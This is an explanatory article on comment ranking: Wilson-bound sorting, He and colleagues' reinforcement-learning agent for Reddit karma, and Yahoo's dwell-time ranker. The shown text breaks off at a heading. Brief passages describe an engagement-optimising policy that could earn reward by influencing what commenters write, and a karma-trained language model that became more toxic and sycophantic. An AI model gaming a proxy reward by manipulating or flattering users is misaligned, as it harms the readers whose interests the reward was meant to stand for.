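# Reinforcement learning for ranking and moderating online discussions, and the risks of optimising engagement scores

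## The basic ideas of comment ranking and reinforcement learning

Comment ranking is the choice of which comments in an online discussion readers see, and in what order. Most news sites, forums and social networks leave this choice to software, which may apply a formula to readers' votes or predict how readers will react. Some platforms and researchers have instead used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by letting it act, scoring the outcome and making high-scoring actions more likely. The score is nearly always based on something a platform can count, such as votes, replies or reading time, and it can be high even when the discussion is poor.

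Suppose a news article has 5,000 comments and a reader will look at ten. The other 4,990 have no effect on that reader. Real articles can have far more comments than this. Vespa's *Serving article comments using reinforcement learning of a neural net*, which describes the comment system on Yahoo's news, finance and sports pages, mentions articles with hundreds of thousands.

### Threads, votes and sorting rules

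Comments in online discussions usually form a tree. On Reddit, one of the largest discussion forums, the root is a user's post, and other users reply to the post or to one another. Readers vote comments up or down, and Reddit combines the votes into a score called karma, which changes while people are still reacting and settles as the discussion trails off. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Combinatorial Action Space* (He, Ostendorf and colleagues, 2016) describes software trained to pick out popular Reddit comments. It reports that a comment with low karma quite often leads to more replies, and more popular ones, than a neighbouring comment with higher karma. A ranking that uses only a comment's own votes will push such a comment down, along with its replies.

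The simplest way to order comments is by date, but this ignores what anyone thought of them. Sorting by votes uses that information, but Miller (2009), in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, describes flaws in two obvious methods. Subtracting downvotes from upvotes puts an item with 5,500 upvotes and 4,500 downvotes (55% positive) above one with 600 upvotes and 400 downvotes (60% positive), only because more people voted on it. Sorting by the share of positive votes puts an item with just two votes, both positive, above one with 100 positive votes and one negative.

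Miller's remedy is to ask how low the true share of positive votes could plausibly be, given the votes so far, and to sort by that. The statistician Edwin Wilson worked out the formula in 1927:

lower bound = ( p̂ + z²/2n − z √[ ( p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4n ) / n ] ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p̂ is the observed share of positive votes, n is the number of votes, and z is 1.96 for a 95% confidence interval. With few votes the bound sits far below p̂, and it closes in as votes accumulate. Three comments are enough to make the methods disagree completely:

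| Votes up / down | Net votes | Share positive | Wilson lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 1 | 100% | 0.21 |
| 10 / 1 | 9 | 91% | 0.62 |
| 40 / 20 | 20 | 67% | 0.54 |

Each column has a different winner. Reddit adopted the Wilson bound for its "best" order in 2009 (Stack Overflow, *Alternate Sorting Orders*, 2009). Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, was hesitant to follow because it had far fewer votes to work with. Its downvotes were also probably rarer, since casting one reduces the voter's reputation on the site. Another concern was that readers would be confused to find a lower-scoring answer above a higher-scoring one. This matters more than it may seem, because anyone can check an order that follows a visible number.

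Other formulas also take age into account. Documentation by mitodl, a software group at MIT, describes the "hot" order in Reddit's open-source code. To rank level with a newer item, an older one needs ten times as many net votes for every 12.5 hours between them.

### Ranking, moderation and personal recommendation

Ranking sets the order of comments, while moderation decides which comments may stay and on what terms. A human or automatic moderator can remove a comment, reduce its visibility or warn its author. The New York Times keeps ranking and moderation fairly separate. According to the newspaper's *The Comments Section*, staff use its community guidelines to approve or remove comments, while a "Reader Picks" tab shows the comments readers have recommended most.

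Facebook combines ranking and moderation. Meta's *Facebook Feed Ranked Comments AI system*, updated in April 2026, describes a sequence in which the system checks whether the viewer may see each comment, places certain comments first (the viewer's own, friends', the post author's), scores and orders the rest, and then filters out those that may break the rules. It also predicts how likely a comment is to be spam or abuse, and demotes it accordingly. Demotion is a form of moderation because hardly anyone will read a comment ranked thousands of places down, even though it hasn't been deleted. Readers can instead choose "Newest", or "All comments", which includes comments that the filters may have hidden.

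Personal recommendation fits the order to the individual reader, as Facebook's system does using each person's recent activity. He et al. instead tried to predict what a whole community would find interesting. A community-wide ranking is easier to study from outside because everyone sees the same page, whereas a personal ranking has to be sampled reader by reader.

### Engagement, quality and proxies

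Engagement means measurable reactions to content, such as votes, replies, shares and time spent (usually called dwell time). Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) also count downvotes as engagement in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a paper that grew out of a workshop with people from seven major platforms. Reactions count whatever their motive, including angry replies and time spent rereading something in disbelief.

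Quality is harder to define. For a comment, it might mean accuracy, civility, relevance to the article or sound reasoning, and comments often have some of these qualities but lack others. For example, a correction can be accurate but insulting, a polite comment can repeat a falsehood, and a well-argued one can be irrelevant to the article. Institutions also use different criteria. Moderators at The New York Times choose "NYT Picks" for the breadth, depth and diversity of the conversation, including personal anecdotes and good questions. Meta looks for comments that are relevant, insightful, respectful or funny, so a joke could meet its criteria without adding breadth or depth to a discussion.

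Software cannot measure quality directly, so designers use a proxy, which is something measurable that stands in for the real goal. The usual proxy is votes. Votes leave out everyone who read a comment, thought it mediocre and moved on, so Miller suggested that positive votes per view might work better than positive votes per vote. Surveys come closer to the goal, because a platform can ask readers whether something was worth their time. But few people answer them, so platforms train models to predict the missing answers, and one platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real answers.

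How well engagement measures quality is an empirical question. Many of the workshop's participants had found that the two were negatively related on their own platforms, sometimes strongly, though not everywhere. Their testimony is valuable because they have access to the data, but the relationship is hard to measure. Readers react only to items that a ranking has already selected, often for both engagement and quality, and this selection can hide or distort the underlying relationship.

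### Reinforcement learning in a comment section

In the earlier example of an article with 5,000 comments, software could pick ten to show, record what happens, and pick again as new comments arrive. Reinforcement learning has standard terms for the parts of this process. The state is the information available to the software when it chooses: the article, the comments and their votes so far, what the system has already shown, and perhaps something about the reader. The action is the choice of ten comments and their order. There are roughly 10³⁷ possible choices, so practical systems need a shortcut, such as scoring comments one at a time. The reward is the number the system is trained to maximise, such as the votes those comments collect. The policy is the rule for choosing an action given the state.

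A choice made now can have effects later, so the system needs a way to add up rewards over time. The usual one is the discounted return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Each r is the reward at one step, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. Suppose comment A will earn 50 votes and no replies, while comment B will earn 10 votes and then draw a reply that earns 60. With γ at 0.9, B is worth 10 + 0.9 × 60 = 64, which is more than A's 50. With γ at 0.5, B is worth only 40, so A ranks higher. The designer's choice of γ can therefore determine which comment readers see.

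The Q-value of an action is the discounted reward that the system can expect if it takes that action in the present state and follows its policy from then on. In symbols, Q(s, a) = E[G | s, a], where s is the state, a is the action and E is an average over everything that might happen next. The system starts with poor estimates of these values and corrects them as rewards come in. If showing B led to more votes than the estimate implied, the estimates for B and for comments like B go up. Once the estimates are good, the policy can simply be to take the action with the highest Q-value.

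A policy gradient method directly adjusts the policy, which here is a set of numbers that turn the features of comments into probabilities of showing them in one order or another. The system draws an order, shows it, and compares the return with a baseline, typically the expected return. If readers usually stay 60 seconds and one stays 90 with this order, the method shifts the numbers slightly to make that order more probable. If the reader stays only 20 seconds, it makes the order slightly less probable. A single visit is weak evidence, since the reader may have left the page open while doing something else. Over many thousands of visits, such chance effects tend to cancel out, and the policy gradually shifts towards orders that produced higher returns.

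In the simplest case, an action affects only the immediate reward and has no influence on the situations that follow. This is called a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine, because it resembles a gambler playing several machines with unknown payouts to find the best one. A bandit algorithm learns by trial and error but does not plan ahead. A contextual bandit also uses information about the situation, such as who the reader is. *Reinforcement Learning for Recommendations and Search* describes one that Yahoo used to recommend news articles. It combined features of readers with features of articles, so clicks on one article could inform its choices about others.

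Gamblers who always play the machine that has paid best so far may never discover a better one. The remedy is exploration, which means sometimes showing comments in an order that the system does not rate best, to learn from the reaction. One method shows the apparent best order nine times in ten and a random one the tenth time. The patent *Ranking user comments on media using reinforcement learning* (2023) covers a more graded version, which draws the whole order at random, with probabilities that depend on the comments' scores.

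Reddit's rule ranks comments by the Wilson lower bound, the lower end of the plausible range, so a new comment with one upvote ranks near the bottom. A well-known family of bandit methods instead ranks options by an upper bound, on the grounds that an uncertain option is worth trying. If the three comments in the table were ranked by the top of the Wilson interval, the new comment would come first, at 1.00, against 0.98 and 0.77 for the others. Reddit's rule helps current readers avoid bad comments, while the bandit rule uses some of their attention to find out what later readers would like.

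### Sorting formulas, reaction predictors and learning policies

People often speak of "the algorithm" as though all ranking software worked alike. It helps to separate three designs.

A sorting formula, like those above, is a fixed calculation based on votes and age. It does not learn about readers, so the order of comments changes only when their votes or ages change.

A reaction predictor learns from past behaviour how likely a reader is to like, answer or report a given item. The system then multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results to get a weighted engagement score. Lada, Wang and Yan, in *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?*, explain why Facebook combines the predictions. Their imaginary user is more likely to like a friend's running video than an article about the Milky Way, but more likely to comment on the article, so ranking by likes would give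 a different order from ranking by comments. Meta's *Instagram Comments AI system* lists similar predictions for comments, including the chance that a reader will scroll past without reading. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a weighted sum like this is typically the core of a platform's ranking, often with hundreds of further terms and adjustments. X has published weights of its own. The predictors use machine learning but not reinforcement learning, because they are trained to forecast reactions accurately, and people decide how much weight each reaction gets.

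A learning policy uses the reward to learn which choices raise it. Yahoo's comment ranker, which used reading time, is the main live example in comment sections.

Whichever design a platform uses, somebody has to choose the target. The target is easy to see in a sorting formula, which might rank comments by net votes or by the share of votes that are positive. It is harder to see in a predictor, where it depends on the weight given to each predicted reaction. Suppose one comment has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and another has 4% and 5%. If likes and replies count equally, the first comment ranks higher, with a score of 0.11 to 0.09. If a reply counts five times as much as a like, the second ranks higher, with 0.29 to 0.15. YouTube changed its target in 2012 from clicks to a mixture of clicks and watch time, and reported that clicks fell at first but more users kept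 coming back in the long run. In a learning policy, the target is the reward, and training favours any choice that raises it, including choices the designers never had in mind.

A learning policy also experiments on readers as part of ordinary service. It does this whenever it explores, without staff planning each trial, and some readers get a worse page as a result. Platforms with predictors run experiments too, but staff design them. Cunningham and colleagues report that the trials needed to find the best weights are so large and slow that platforms can try only a small part of the possible combinations.

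Prediction and reinforcement learning are less distinct than their definitions suggest. Engineers retrain predictors on reactions to pages that earlier versions of the same predictors arranged, so a predictor's output affects its future training data. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) treats learning from the results of one's own past actions as the defining feature of reinforcement learning, but recommends the same documentation for systems that acquire such a loop without being called reinforcement learners. A predictor still has no step that changes the ranking because the previous ranking received a higher reward.

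Reinforcement learning may also add planning over time. A predictor can look ahead a little, as Facebook's does when it estimates whether a comment will generate meaningful replies, but only as far as its designers have chosen. Unlike a bandit, a learning policy with a high discount factor can favour a dull comment now because it tends to lead to good results several steps later.

Planning can also turn side effects into a source of reward. Lambert and colleagues give the example of a news recommender that aims at clicks. Editors notice what it promotes and start writing clickbait headlines. Commenters can adapt to a ranking in the same way, whether it comes from a formula, a predictor or a learning policy. A formula or a predictor does not take this adaptation into account. But if a learning policy plans far enough ahead, and its rewards include reactions to comments that people have yet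 to write, it can earn reward by influencing what they write.

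## Training an agent to pick popular Reddit comments

By their own account, He and colleagues were the first to use deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks) to follow popular discussions on social media. Their software, or agent, reads a Reddit thread as it grows and repeatedly picks a few new comments to follow. Its reward is the karma those comments end up with.

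### Predicting karma with supervised learning

A year earlier, Jaech, Zayats and colleagues (2015) had tried a simpler version of the problem in *Talking to the crowd*. They gave their software ten comments posted consecutively in the same thread and had it predict which would end up with the most karma. Using consecutive comments kept topic and timing roughly equal, which matters because early comments tend to collect more votes. The software used supervised learning, which means it learned from examples with known answers.

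Most Reddit comments give the agent little to learn from. Slightly more than half have exactly one point, meaning that nobody but the author has voted, and only 5% have less than one.

On askscience, a subreddit (topic forum) for science questions, a random pick was right 15.9% of the time, which is more than one in ten because of ties. Using timing and the pattern of replies raised this to 21.8%, and adding information about the wording and the author raised it to 25.3%. On askmen and worldnews, however, the extra information made the predictions slightly worse. The wording helped more with unpopular comments than with popular ones. The software could distinguish positive from negative karma about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but high from middling karma only 62% of the time.

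Each list of ten was a separate problem, so a wrong prediction had no effect on which comments came next.

### The tracking task

He and colleagues turned the problem into a sequence of linked choices:

1. A simulator picks a past Reddit thread at random, and the agent starts from the post at its root.
2. When ten new comments have appeared beneath whatever the agent is following, it picks K of them, where K is a number from 2 to 5.
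3. The agent receives a reward equal to the total karma of the comments it picked.
4. It now follows only those comments, so the next ten candidates come from the replies beneath them.
5. This continues until no new comments appear, which ends the episode.

The state is the original post plus everything the agent has followed so far, and the action is a set of K comments.

Because of step 4, skipping a comment also means losing all the replies beneath it. In one example thread from He and colleagues, the comment "Yeah, politics aside, this one looks much cooler" had less karma than its neighbour, "looks more like zom-bama", but it led to more replies, and those replies were more popular.

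Suppose, for simplicity, that the agent can follow only one comment at a time. Comment A will earn 50 karma, and nobody will reply to it. Comment B will earn 10, then lead to a reply that earns 40, which in turn leads to another that earns 40. He and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9, which makes B worth

10 + 0.9 × 40 + 0.9² × 40 = 10 + 36 + 32.4 = 78.4

A is worth only 50, although an agent that considered only the next reward would choose it.

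### How the agent learns the values

The agent does not have these numbers in advance. It estimates them by Q-learning, which corrects an estimate after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the karma just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is a new estimate of the action's value, which combines the observed karma with a prediction of later karma. The bracketed term is the new estimate minus the old one, and the learning rate η sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one.

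Each update uses information from only one step ahead, so the karma of B's replies affects B's estimate in stages. Suppose all estimates start at zero. At first, the updates move B's estimate towards 10, far below A's 50. Once the estimate for the last reply has reached 40, the estimate for the reply before it can rise to 40 + 0.9 × 40 = 76. B's estimate can then rise to 10 + 0.9 × 76 = 78.4.

Until that happens, A looks better, so the agent has to explore. He and colleagues had their agent choose at random one time in ten, during both training and testing. They also stored up to 10,000 past steps so that the agent could learn from each one more than once.

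A neural network estimated the value of each state, because a table of values would be useless for new threads, which contain new text. The network was tiny by today's standards, with two hidden layers of 20 units each. Its input recorded which of 5,000 common words appeared in the text, but not their order. The agent also had no information about when people posted the comments or how the first readers reacted.

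### Choosing a set of comments

There are 45 ways to pick two comments out of ten, 120 ways to pick three and 252 ways to pick five. He et al. limited the computation by considering only ten randomly drawn sets at each step, but they still needed a way to value each set.

The agent's design started from the deep reinforcement relevance network (DRRN). In a DRRN, one network turns the text of the state into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the text of the action. The DRRN then multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the products to get the Q-value.

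DRRN-Sum does this for each comment separately and adds the results:

Q(s, {c₁, …, c_K}) = Q(s, c₁) + … + Q(s, c_K)

The best set is then the K comments with the highest individual values, and a comment's value doesn't depend on what else is in the set. DRRN-BiLSTM adds a bidirectional long short-term memory network, which processes the chosen comments as a sequence in both directions and combines them into one representation of the set. The value of adding a comment can therefore depend on the others.

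He and colleagues illustrate the difference between DRRN-Sum and DRRN-BiLSTM with a thread about cosmic events that the universe is too young to have produced. Two replies say that white dwarf stars will eventually become black dwarfs. Adding the second reply to the first raised DRRN-Sum's estimate of the set's value by 86%, but DRRN-BiLSTM's by only 26%. He and colleagues suggest that DRRN-BiLSTM accounts better for redundancy.

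The smaller increase makes sense if the aim is to inform a reader, who learns little from the second reply. But the reward is total karma, and a comment that repeats a point still contributes all of its karma. Redundancy can reduce the reward only indirectly, if readers give fewer votes to a comment that repeats its neighbour or if both comments lead to good replies that compete for the same K places. He and colleagues don't say how much karma the two replies earned, so it is unclear which estimate was closer.

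### Results on past threads

He and colleagues used threads from five subreddits: askscience, askmen, todayilearned, worldnews and nfl. They kept only threads with at least 100 comments, trained on 90% of them, tested on the other 10%, and averaged the results of five runs. Their most detailed results are for askscience. The table shows each method's average karma per episode and how much of the distance from random choice to the upper bound it covered.

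| Method | K = 3 | Share of gap | K = 5 | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 321.3 | 0% | 561.3 | 0% |
| Linear model | 656.2 | 19% | 861.6 | 17% |
| DRRN-Sum | 704.3 | 21% | 942.3 | 22% |
| DRRN-BiLSTM | 711.1 | 22% | 980.9 | 24% |
| Upper bound | 2109.0 | 100% | 2298.0 | 100% |

The upper bound comes from searching finished threads using their final karma scores, so a real-time system may be unable to reach it. The bound is nearly as high when K is 2 (1991.3) as when K is 5. A few branches hold most of the karma, and an agent that misses them early has little karma left to collect.

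The linear model, which has no hidden layers, was also trained by Q-learning, so the gap between it and DRRN-BiLSTM measures the benefit of neural networks, not of reinforcement learning. Neural networks helped only modestly. With K at 3, DRRN-BiLSTM beat random choice by 390 points, and the linear model beat it by 335.

Reading the set as a whole made even less difference. With K = 3, DRRN-BiLSTM was only 7 points ahead of DRRN-Sum, and the standard deviations across runs were 9 and 20 points. Its lead grew to 39 points with K = 5, which fits the idea that larger sets contain more repetition. But askscience supplied only about 940 threads, so each test used roughly 94, and a few very popular threads could have strongly affected the average.

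He and colleagues tested whether planning ahead helps by comparing their agent with a version that ignores future rewards. They say that this version performed "significantly worse" with the same inputs, but they give no figures. They treat the result as their justification for using reinforcement learning. They also report no comparison with a supervised ranker like the one Jaech and colleagues built, and they acknowledge that their models would benefit from information about timing.

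Covering about a fifth of the gap may still be respectable for a task this hard. *The Influence of Text Variation on User Engagement in Cross-Platform Content Sharing* (2025) reports that in earlier studies, people barely beat random guessing when predicting which posts would be popular.

### Searching every set and adding news

When there are 120 possible sets, ten drawn at random will include the best one only one time in twelve. *Reinforcement Learning with External Knowledge and Two-Stage Q-functions* (He, Ostendorf and He, 2017) replaced the random draw with a two-stage search. DRRN-Sum first values each of the ten comments individually and adds up those values to give every possible set a rough score. DRRN-BiLSTM then rescores only the highest-scoring sets and picks the best.

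On askscience with K at 3, this raised the average from 711.1 to 833.9, closing about 29% of the gap. Most of the improvement came from considering every set, since DRRN-Sum alone reached 793.1 when it did so. With K at 5, the second stage added almost nothing (1101.3 against 1099.4). This fits poorly with the idea that DRRN-BiLSTM's advantage comes from detecting redundancy, which should matter most in large sets.

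In the 2017 paper, the agent also received earlier worldnews posts and their top comments as background knowledge. The system weighs each post using four features: whether it is less than a day old, whether it is less than a week old, how similar its wording is to the current discussion, and how much karma it has. Training determines how much each feature counts. The system then adds a weighted blend of the posts to the state, a technique known as attention. In tests where the agent followed one comment at a time, the background knowledge improved results on all five subreddits in the paper.

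The agent sometimes chose odd background material. For a question about giving Mars an atmosphere like Earth's, the posts it weighted most heavily were at least about Mars, although one concerned a plan for a reality television show there. For a question about whether the sun differs from other stars, the top post was about filming a Star Wars episode in the desert. He et al. observe that the posts in this second example reflected popularity more than relevance.

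The agent did much worse outside askscience. With the two-stage search and K at 3, it covered about 13% of the gap on todayilearned, 7% on politics and 3% on askmen. A figure for askwomen would be unreliable because the paper lists the same random score (132.4) and upper bound (651.4) for askwomen as for askmen. Two forums are very unlikely to match so exactly, and the 2016 paper gives these values for askmen, so the askwomen entries are probably a copying error.

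### Limits of the simulation

In both papers, people had finished voting before the agent saw the thread. The simulator could therefore show a comment's final karma as soon as the agent picked it, whereas a live system would have to wait for the votes. Jaech and colleagues waited at least 48 hours before collecting a post's comments, because most posts had received all their comments by then.

A bigger limitation is that the agent's picks never change the votes or the replies, because no extra readers see the comments it follows. The agent can plan ahead only by finding the branches where popular comments will appear. A system that ranks comments for live readers can also make a comment popular and influence what people write.

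Neither paper measures quality. The agent would get the same reward for picking the white dwarf replies if their astronomy were wrong, as long as they received the same votes. No readers judged whether its selections were worth reading. Karma is also a biased measure of what readers value, partly because comments that appear early or near the top get more votes.

Adding up karma over time also favours longer branches. With a discount factor of 0.9, a branch that yields 10 karma at every step indefinitely is worth 100, twice as much as a 50-karma comment that answers the question so well that nobody needs to reply. The longer branch could be a patient explanation with many follow-up questions or a long quarrel.

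### Karma and language models

Later researchers have mostly kept using Reddit's votes but changed the task. *Conversation Modeling on Reddit using a Graph-Structured LSTM* (Zayats and Ostendorf, 2017) returned to supervised prediction, using a network whose connections follow both the reply tree and the order in which comments appeared.

In *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained language models on 133 million pairs of Reddit comments. To limit the effect of timing, they paired replies to the same comment only if they were posted within an hour of each other. Separate models predicted a reply's net votes, the number of direct replies, and the length of the conversation that followed. Net votes correlated only weakly with the other two measures (0.35 and 0.33), and the model trained on votes predicted reply counts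 poorly. If He and colleagues had used the number of replies as the reward, their agent would probably have learned to follow rather different comments.

Gao and colleagues used their models to choose among machine-written replies. The main change that language models have brought is that karma can now help train systems that write comments, as well as systems that select them. A common method is to train a reward model, which predicts how people would judge a piece of text, and then use reinforcement learning to make a language model produce text that the reward model scores highly.

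In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) paired Reddit comments and treated the one with more upvotes in each pair as better. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which contains 385,000 preferences from 18 subreddits. The dataset treats a comment as preferred if it was posted later than another but still scored higher, since an early start cannot explain its success.

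Votes from some sites are more useful than others for training a reward model. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained the same model on 800,000 pairs from each of several forums. They tested the results on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. The model scored 77.0 when trained on Reddit votes and 84.4 when trained on votes from StackExchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. Wang and colleagues used StackExchange for their main experiments.

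Some of what earns karma is worth encouraging. *The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2025) studied 11 million Reddit posts, adjusting for each poster's record, the timing and the community. Each standard deviation of clearer writing raised the odds of a high score by about 40%, while toxicity lowered them by about 5%. These estimates concern posts, so they may not apply to comments, and they assume that no unmeasured factor affects both the wording and the score.

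In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) tested what happens when karma becomes the reward for a language model. Their reward model used a comment and its context to predict whether the comment had earned at least 40% of its parent's score, and was right 71% of the time. They then used it to train six language models by reinforcement learning, once with ordinary chat conversations and once with Reddit discussions.

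After training on chat conversations, all six models did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Scott and Roberts describe the loss of factual accuracy as consistent and attribute it to the reward itself. But three of the six, all from the Pythia family, did better on TruthfulQA after training on Reddit discussions, so the effect depends on the model and the training data. All six also became slightly better at recognising humour, and five produced less toxic text after training on chat conversations.

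Scott and Roberts also found that predicting karma more accurately can make a reward model less useful. Adding the subreddit and posting time to their reward model's inputs improved its predictions. But Falcon 1B, one of the two language models they trained with this version, became more toxic and more inclined to agree with users than before training. The subreddit and posting time help predict a comment's karma but contain no information about how to write a good reply.

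Other researchers now treat writing a popular comment as a task in its own right. *HotComment* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests comments that language models write in response to Chinese news articles and videos. Part of the score comes from models trained on real likes and part from simulated users, so a comment can count as popular before any person has read it.

One of the eight tests in *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to the original task. It replays Reddit posts and comments in chronological order over simulated weeks, and language-model agents recommend posts they predict will become popular. As in the earlier simulator, the agents cannot affect what happens. The test uses only material from after March 1, 2026, because a language model may have been trained on older threads.

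These agents do not learn Q-values. In one version, the system adds a daily record of past recommendations and their outcomes to the text the agent reads. In another, three copies of the agent run side by side, and each day the system counts only the recommendations from the copy with the best record. Jin and colleagues found that differences between repeated runs of the same set-up were the largest source of variation in scores on every task, ahead of the choice of language model.

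Reddit now has its own AI system for selecting comments, Reddit Answers, which responds to a question by finding relevant threads, then summarising and quoting comments from them. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) submitted 10,000 questions to it three times each. Within the threads it retrieved, the system strongly favoured top-level comments that were already prominent, and it was less likely to select accounts of personal experience. An obscure comment with popular replies could be a good choice for the 2016 agent, but it has little chance of appearing in such an answer. The researchers audited the system from the outside, so they could not determine whether Reddit trained it to favour votes or the preference arose in some other way.

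## Ranking comments for live readers by time spent

The Reddit agent that He and colleagues trained followed threads that had already ended, so its choices could not change them. Yahoo's comment ranker worked on live pages, where it chose which comments to show beneath articles and used the time readers spent on those comments to adjust later rankings.

Vespa, whose open-source software stored and served the comments, described the live system in an engineering post. Yahoo also patented the method as *Ranking user comments on media using reinforcement learning*, with Kapil Thadani and six others as inventors. It applied on June 19, 2019, and received the patent on April 11, 2023. A patent can cover versions that a company never builds, so the post is the better guide to what readers saw.

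### From a handwritten formula to a neural network

Yahoo first ranked comments with a formula whose weights staff had set by hand. To improve on it, the team needed a measurable target. According to Vespa, the team wanted readers to find the comments interesting, and it used dwell time and actions such as replies and votes as a proxy for interest. In the patent, the usual reward is dwell time alone.

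The team had no correct answers for supervised learning to work from, because ten comments can appear in 3,628,800 orders and no one knows which would hold a given reader longest. The inventors use the same point in the patent to argue against training a model to predict dwell time, but this argument is weaker than it looks, since past orders and reading times are a reasonable basis for prediction. The bigger difficulty is that a fixed formula produces little variety in the orders readers see. If it always puts comments with many votes at the top, its records contain no evidence of what happens when a comment with few votes goes there.

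When a reader opens an article with, say, 3,000 comments, the system first looks up each comment's features. The features in the patent include upvotes, downvotes, replies, shares, abuse reports, age, and a toxicity score based on signs such as racial slurs and death threats. The live system also used the author's reputation, which it stored once per author so that a change applied immediately to everything that person had written.

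A neural network then turns the features into one score per comment. Vespa's published configuration has nine inputs, two hidden layers of nine units each, and a total of 190 adjustable numbers. Unlike a weighted sum, even a network this small can make one feature's effect on the score depend on another feature. Ten upvotes in five minutes may be a better sign than ten upvotes in two days, and the network can learn this without a hand-written rule.

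On very busy articles, the network scored only some of the comments. A formula called freshnessRank, which needed less computation and whose name suggests that it favoured new comments, first picked up to 2,000 on each machine that searched the article's comments. Yahoo split its comments into 6 to 12 partitions in each region, so the network could score perhaps 12,000 to 24,000 for one page view. That is enough for most articles. On an article with 200,000 comments, however, the network would have left roughly nine in ten unscored, and could not have promoted them however it was trained.

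### Drawing an order at random

Yahoo drew the order of comments at random rather than sorting them by score, but comments with higher scores were more likely to appear near the top. Vespa mentions only a sampling algorithm that perturbs the ranking. The patent specifies the Plackett–Luce model, which uses the scores to assign a probability to every possible order.

*Individually Fair Ranking* (2021) explains that the model fills one place at a time. It draws the first item, then draws the second from those that remain, and continues until every place is full. At each draw, an item's chance of being chosen is proportional to e raised to the power of its score.

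For example, if three comments, A, B and C, have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are e² = 7.39, e¹ = 2.72 and e⁰ = 1, which add up to 11.11. A's chance of coming first is 7.39/11.11, or about 67%. B's is 24% and C's is 9%. If A comes first, only B and C remain, and B's chance of coming second is 2.72/3.72, or 73%.

The probability of a complete order is the product of the probabilities of its draws. *Reinforcement Learning to Rank Using Coarse-grained Rewards* (2022) gives the general formula, which for three comments comes to

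P(A, B, C) = e^s(A) / [e^s(A) + e^s(B) + e^s(C)] × e^s(B) / [e^s(B) + e^s(C)]

where s is a comment's score. The third draw has only one possible result, so it doesn't affect the product. The six orders have these probabilities:

| Order | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 49% |
| B, A, C | 22% |
| A, C, B | 18% |
| C, A, B | 7% |
| B, C, A | 3% |
| C, B, A | 2% |

Just over half of readers would see a different order from the one the network rates best. Most of them would see that order with two neighbouring comments swapped, and only one in 40 would see it reversed. The Reddit agent explored more crudely, by ignoring its estimates one time in ten.

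The gaps between the scores determine how much the system explores. If the three scores were 4, 2 and 0, A would come first 87% of the time. Training that pushes the scores apart therefore reduces exploration, even if no one changes a setting. Exploration also depends on the number of comments. For one comment to have an even chance of first place against 4,999 others with equal scores, its score must be about 8.5 points higher than theirs. A lead of 2 points, which is enough for A to usually come first among three comments, would give it a chance of only about one in 700.

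### Turning reading times into new scores

Suppose the reader sees the order B, A, C and stays for 90 seconds, when 60 is normal. For each draw, the policy gradient method raises the score of the comment that came up by one minus the probability it had, and lowers the score of each other comment still in the draw by that comment's probability. It then multiplies these changes by the amount by which the reward exceeded the norm:

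new score = old score + η × (reward − baseline) × change

B had a 24% chance of first place, so the first draw contributes changes of −0.67 for A, +0.76 for B and −0.09 for C. A then had an 88% chance of taking second place ahead of C, so the second draw adds 0.12 for A and subtracts 0.12 for C. The total changes are −0.55 for A, +0.76 for B and −0.21 for C. With time measured in minutes, the reward is 0.5 above the baseline, so if the learning rate η is 0.2, the scores move from 2, 1 and 0 to about 1.95, 1.08 and −0.02.

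The probability of the order B, A, C rises from 21.6% to 23.6%. If the reader had left after 30 seconds, the score changes would have had the opposite signs, and the probability would have fallen to 19.6%. B's score changes more than A's because B was unlikely to come first, and unlikely draws have larger effects than likely ones.

In the real system, the method changes the scores by adjusting the network's weights, so the network learns about types of comment, and this carries over to other articles. If B was new and had few votes, other new comments with few votes will score slightly higher everywhere. The network cannot learn anything about B's quality that B's features don't capture.

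A reader's stay also produces only one number for the whole list, so B gets most of the credit even if the reader stayed because of C at the bottom. *Rank-to-engage* (2017) addresses the same problem in lists of Yahoo news articles, where dwell time depended on how the articles were placed relative to one another and there was no clear measure of each one's relevance. But if C is what keeps readers on the page, orders with C near the top will have longer stays on average.

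Detecting such a difference takes many visits. If reading times have a standard deviation of 100 seconds, an average over 100 visits is uncertain by about 10 seconds, and an average over a million visits by a tenth of a second. Yahoo's system handled about 12,000 queries a second, or 43 million an hour. Some of these queries only fetched a comment count to show beside an article, but few other comment sections could have supplied so much data so quickly.

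Some methods train a Plackett–Luce ranker faster than the plain policy gradient does. *Computationally Efficient Optimization of Plackett-Luce Ranking Models for Relevance and Fairness* (2021) compares several on public search data, giving each the same amount of computing time. On a dataset from Yahoo, the plain policy gradient scored 11.03 on a measure of how well the top five results were chosen, and a version that works placement by placement scored 11.31. A newer family of methods, PL-Rank, did better than both. But search datasets contain a relevance grade for every document, and Yahoo had no such grades for comments, so the plain policy gradient had the advantage of needing only a total reward for each ranking.

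The method also works with much larger scoring models. *Reasoning to Rank* (2026) replaces the small network with a language model, which scores each item. A Plackett–Luce model then samples rankings from the scores, and a policy gradient updates the language model's parameters.

### Retraining every hour

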